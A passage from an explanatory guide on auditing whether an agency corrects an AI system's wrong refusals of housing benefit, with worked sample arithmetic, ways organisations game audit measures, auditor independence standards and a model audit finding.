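The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of people. If the agency only just met its marks, officers would miss about 280 of the AI's roughly 1,400 wrong refusals. The appeal route would deter a tenth of these people, and reviewers would wrongly reject a tenth of those who appealed, leaving about 50 people with a wrong refusal. The other 230 or so would have theirs corrected. That is roughly 80% of the 280, which would be a sensible mark for correction coverage next year.

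Whether it is acceptable to leave 50 people without a correction depends on what is at stake. An organisation with the same marks and a hundred times as many decisions would leave about 5,000. That might be tolerable for a platform that demotes posts, but not for an insurer that refuses operations. If the harm is irreversible, the strictest mark should apply to the first decision, because a successful appeal may come too late. In a very small organisation with 30 refusals a year, no sample can show much, so the auditor should read all 30.

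The auditor also has to decide in advance what to do when an interval includes the pass mark, as it does for appeals. If the agency has to show that it passes, 92% isn't enough, because the true figure could be 87%. If the auditor has to show that the agency fails, the same result doesn't prove that either. Where people can lose their homes, it seems right to put the burden of proof on the agency, which can ask for a larger sample if it disagrees.

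### Differences between groups

An agency can meet every standard on average and still fail one group badly. Moreira and colleagues' formal definition of contestability includes the success rate of the group that does worst, but their score leaves it out.

Suppose the panel re-decides 200 refusals of people who read the language of the letters well and 200 of people who don't, and finds 16 wrong refusals in the first group and 32 in the second. The rates of wrong refusal are 8% and 16%, and the interval for the gap between them is about 2 to 14 percentage points. The auditor should report that the gap is probably real but could be trivial or large.

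Searching for the worst group creates false alarms. If ten groups each have a true coverage of 50%, and the auditor checks 40 wrong refusals in each, the lowest measured coverage will typically be about 38% by chance. The auditor should therefore choose the groups before seeing the data and draw enough cases from each.

Applying the same pass mark to every group is better than setting a maximum gap between groups, because an agency could close a gap by treating the group that fares better worse, without helping anyone.

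### How organisations game the measures

Once a measure affects someone's budget or bonus, people will find the easiest way to improve it. The auditor can usually catch this by checking a second measure that the same shortcut doesn't improve.

The simplest case is an override quota, which officers can meet by reversing refusals at random. If they do, overrides bunch at the end of the month, and the share the panel agrees with falls below the agency's current 75%.

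Conceding appeals without review is harder to spot because the people who appealed are happy. The signs are that nobody opened the file or recorded what had gone wrong, and that the organisation keeps refusing other people for the same reason.

An organisation can also reduce its count of appeals by logging complaints as "enquiries", which makes its annual report look better. The auditor should count every contact that ends in a changed decision, whatever its label. At the agency, staff advised six of the 30 test callers to apply again, so the auditor should also look for new applications from people the agency has just refused.

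Staff can also learn to spot the planted errors. If officers know that these usually involve a job with no end date, they will look for that and little else, and the seeded catch rate will rise while the live one stays at 11%. For this reason, the PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year.

Even correction coverage can be gamed by narrowing what counts as a wrong decision. If coverage rises sharply, the auditor should have the panel apply last year's standard to this year's files and check whether coverage still improves.

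### Independence, access and what the profession requires

An auditor who depends on the agency's goodwill may find it hard to report any of this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares in-house, external and combined audits for companies that build advanced AI, but most of the trade-offs apply to a housing agency too. In-house auditors have the best access, but outsiders may feel that the agency is judging its own work. An external firm looks more independent, but it knows less about the agency's daily work and may also want to sell it consultancy. Combining the two is often the best compromise, although somebody then has to coordinate them. Internal auditors could extract the logs, for example, and outside assessors could decide the cases.

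The PCAOB adds that auditors shouldn't use the work of people who lack objectivity, however competent they are. The appeals manager may know the files better than anyone, but shouldn't choose the sample or sit on the panel. Staff who helped design the appeal process shouldn't audit it soon afterwards either.

The agency might also refuse to hand over its logs. The IIA requires internal auditors to discuss such a restriction with management and, if that fails, take it to the board. They must also explain it in the final report. The PCAOB is stricter and requires an auditor whose work has been restricted to decline to give an opinion or withdraw. In a contestability audit, a good rule is never to pass a stage that the organisation wouldn't let anyone test.

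The IIA requires evidence to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. Evidence is more reliable if the auditor obtained it directly or from an independent source, and if other evidence corroborates it. It is sufficient if another competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusion. The auditor should therefore keep the list of sampled cases, the panel's written standard and the reasons for each decision.

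ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, requires holders of its CISA qualification to follow its framework, ITAF. Carmichael (2026), in *Why ITAF 5 Matters*, describes the fifth edition as a move from "Did we follow the process?" to "Can we stand behind the outcome?" This is close to the difference between a procedural test and an effectiveness test. *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, an undated ISACA white paper, was more cautious and advised auditors to concentrate on governance and leave the algorithms alone. Gomez and colleagues warn about audits that stop at governance. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies, but it hadn't patched known security holes.

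Carmichael also encourages auditors to use computers to test every transaction instead of just a sample. This works for faults a computer can recognise, such as the misread wage, but not for deciding whether a refusal was right, which still takes two assessors half an hour each.

### The finding

Internal auditors usually write up a finding under fixed headings, including the condition (what they found) and the criterion (what they should have found). The agency's main finding might read as follows.

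| Element | Finding: the agency does not put right most of its wrong refusals |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agency wrongly refused an estimated 1,264 people in one year and has fully corrected about 191 of those refusals (15%, interval 11% to 19%). Officers reversed about 11% of the AI's wrong refusals. An estimated 931 wrongly refused people never appealed. |
| Criterion | Officers reverse at least 80% of wrong refusals. The appeal route puts off no more than 10% of people with good cases. Within three months, the agency fixes any cause behind ten or more successful appeals and searches for others affected. |
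| Cause | The software counts the last wage from an ended job as current income, and the officers' summary screen omits its date. This explains 147 of the 294 successful appeals. Letters mention appeals only on the back of the second page, and 12 of 30 test callers reached someone who could reopen a case. Officers also seem to notice more errors than they reverse; the audit has not established why. |
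| Effect | About 970 wrongly refused people have received nothing. Another 103 or so won their appeals but are still waiting for payment, a corrected record or both. |
| Recommendation | **Within one month:** pay everyone who has won, correct the shared register, and reopen the 50 wrong refusals that the panel identified. **Within three months:** repair the software and the screen, decide the 410 matching refusals again, and search lost appeals and approvals for the same fault. Move the appeal information to the first page, and let whoever answers the phone reopen a case. Write to everyone else who did not appeal and accept late appeals. |

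The last recommendation is there because the 410 matching refusals can't account for all 931. At least 520 other people have good cases, and the auditor doesn't know who most of them are. Deciding the remaining 8,900 or so files again would take two assessors almost 9,000 hours, so a letter is a reasonable start, provided it is better than the first one.

The IIA also requires the report to name who is responsible for each action and to acknowledge what works. The agency deserves some credit because all 50 of the sampled appeal winners qualified, and three-quarters of the officers' overrides were right. If the director disputes the finding, the auditor can attach the director's statement to the report.

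A procedural audit of the same agency in the same year could have produced this instead:

> An officer with authority to change the result signs every refusal. All 59 sampled letters explained how to appeal. The agency's appeals team has written instructions and reverses decisions where appropriate. We found no exceptions.

Every sentence of that is true, but the board would have had no reason to ask about the 931 people who never appealed, and the software would have kept counting wages from jobs that had ended.

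### When to return

A promise to fix something is only a policy, so it ranks lowest as evidence. The IIA requires internal auditors to confirm that management has acted, and to check more thoroughly when the findings are more serious.

The agency's auditor can check after a month whether the overdue payments have arrived. The new screen needs longer. The PCAOB expects a new control to have run long enough for auditors to test it, and a quarter would be enough here for another seeded-error test with different errors. Officers caught 18 errors last time. To show with 95% confidence that they now meet the 80% mark, they would have to catch at least 105 of 120.

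After that, a yearly audit is probably enough. Gomez and colleagues give this as the usual interval for high-risk areas, with more frequent audits after a serious failure, but warn that audits too close together wear out the staff who have to answer the questions. The auditor should return early if there is a new model, a new screen or a change in the rules, because the old results no longer describe the system in use. If the agency misses its deadlines, the auditor must get an explanation, and the head of internal audit has to judge whether senior managers, by doing nothing, have accepted more risk than the organisation is supposed to tolerate.
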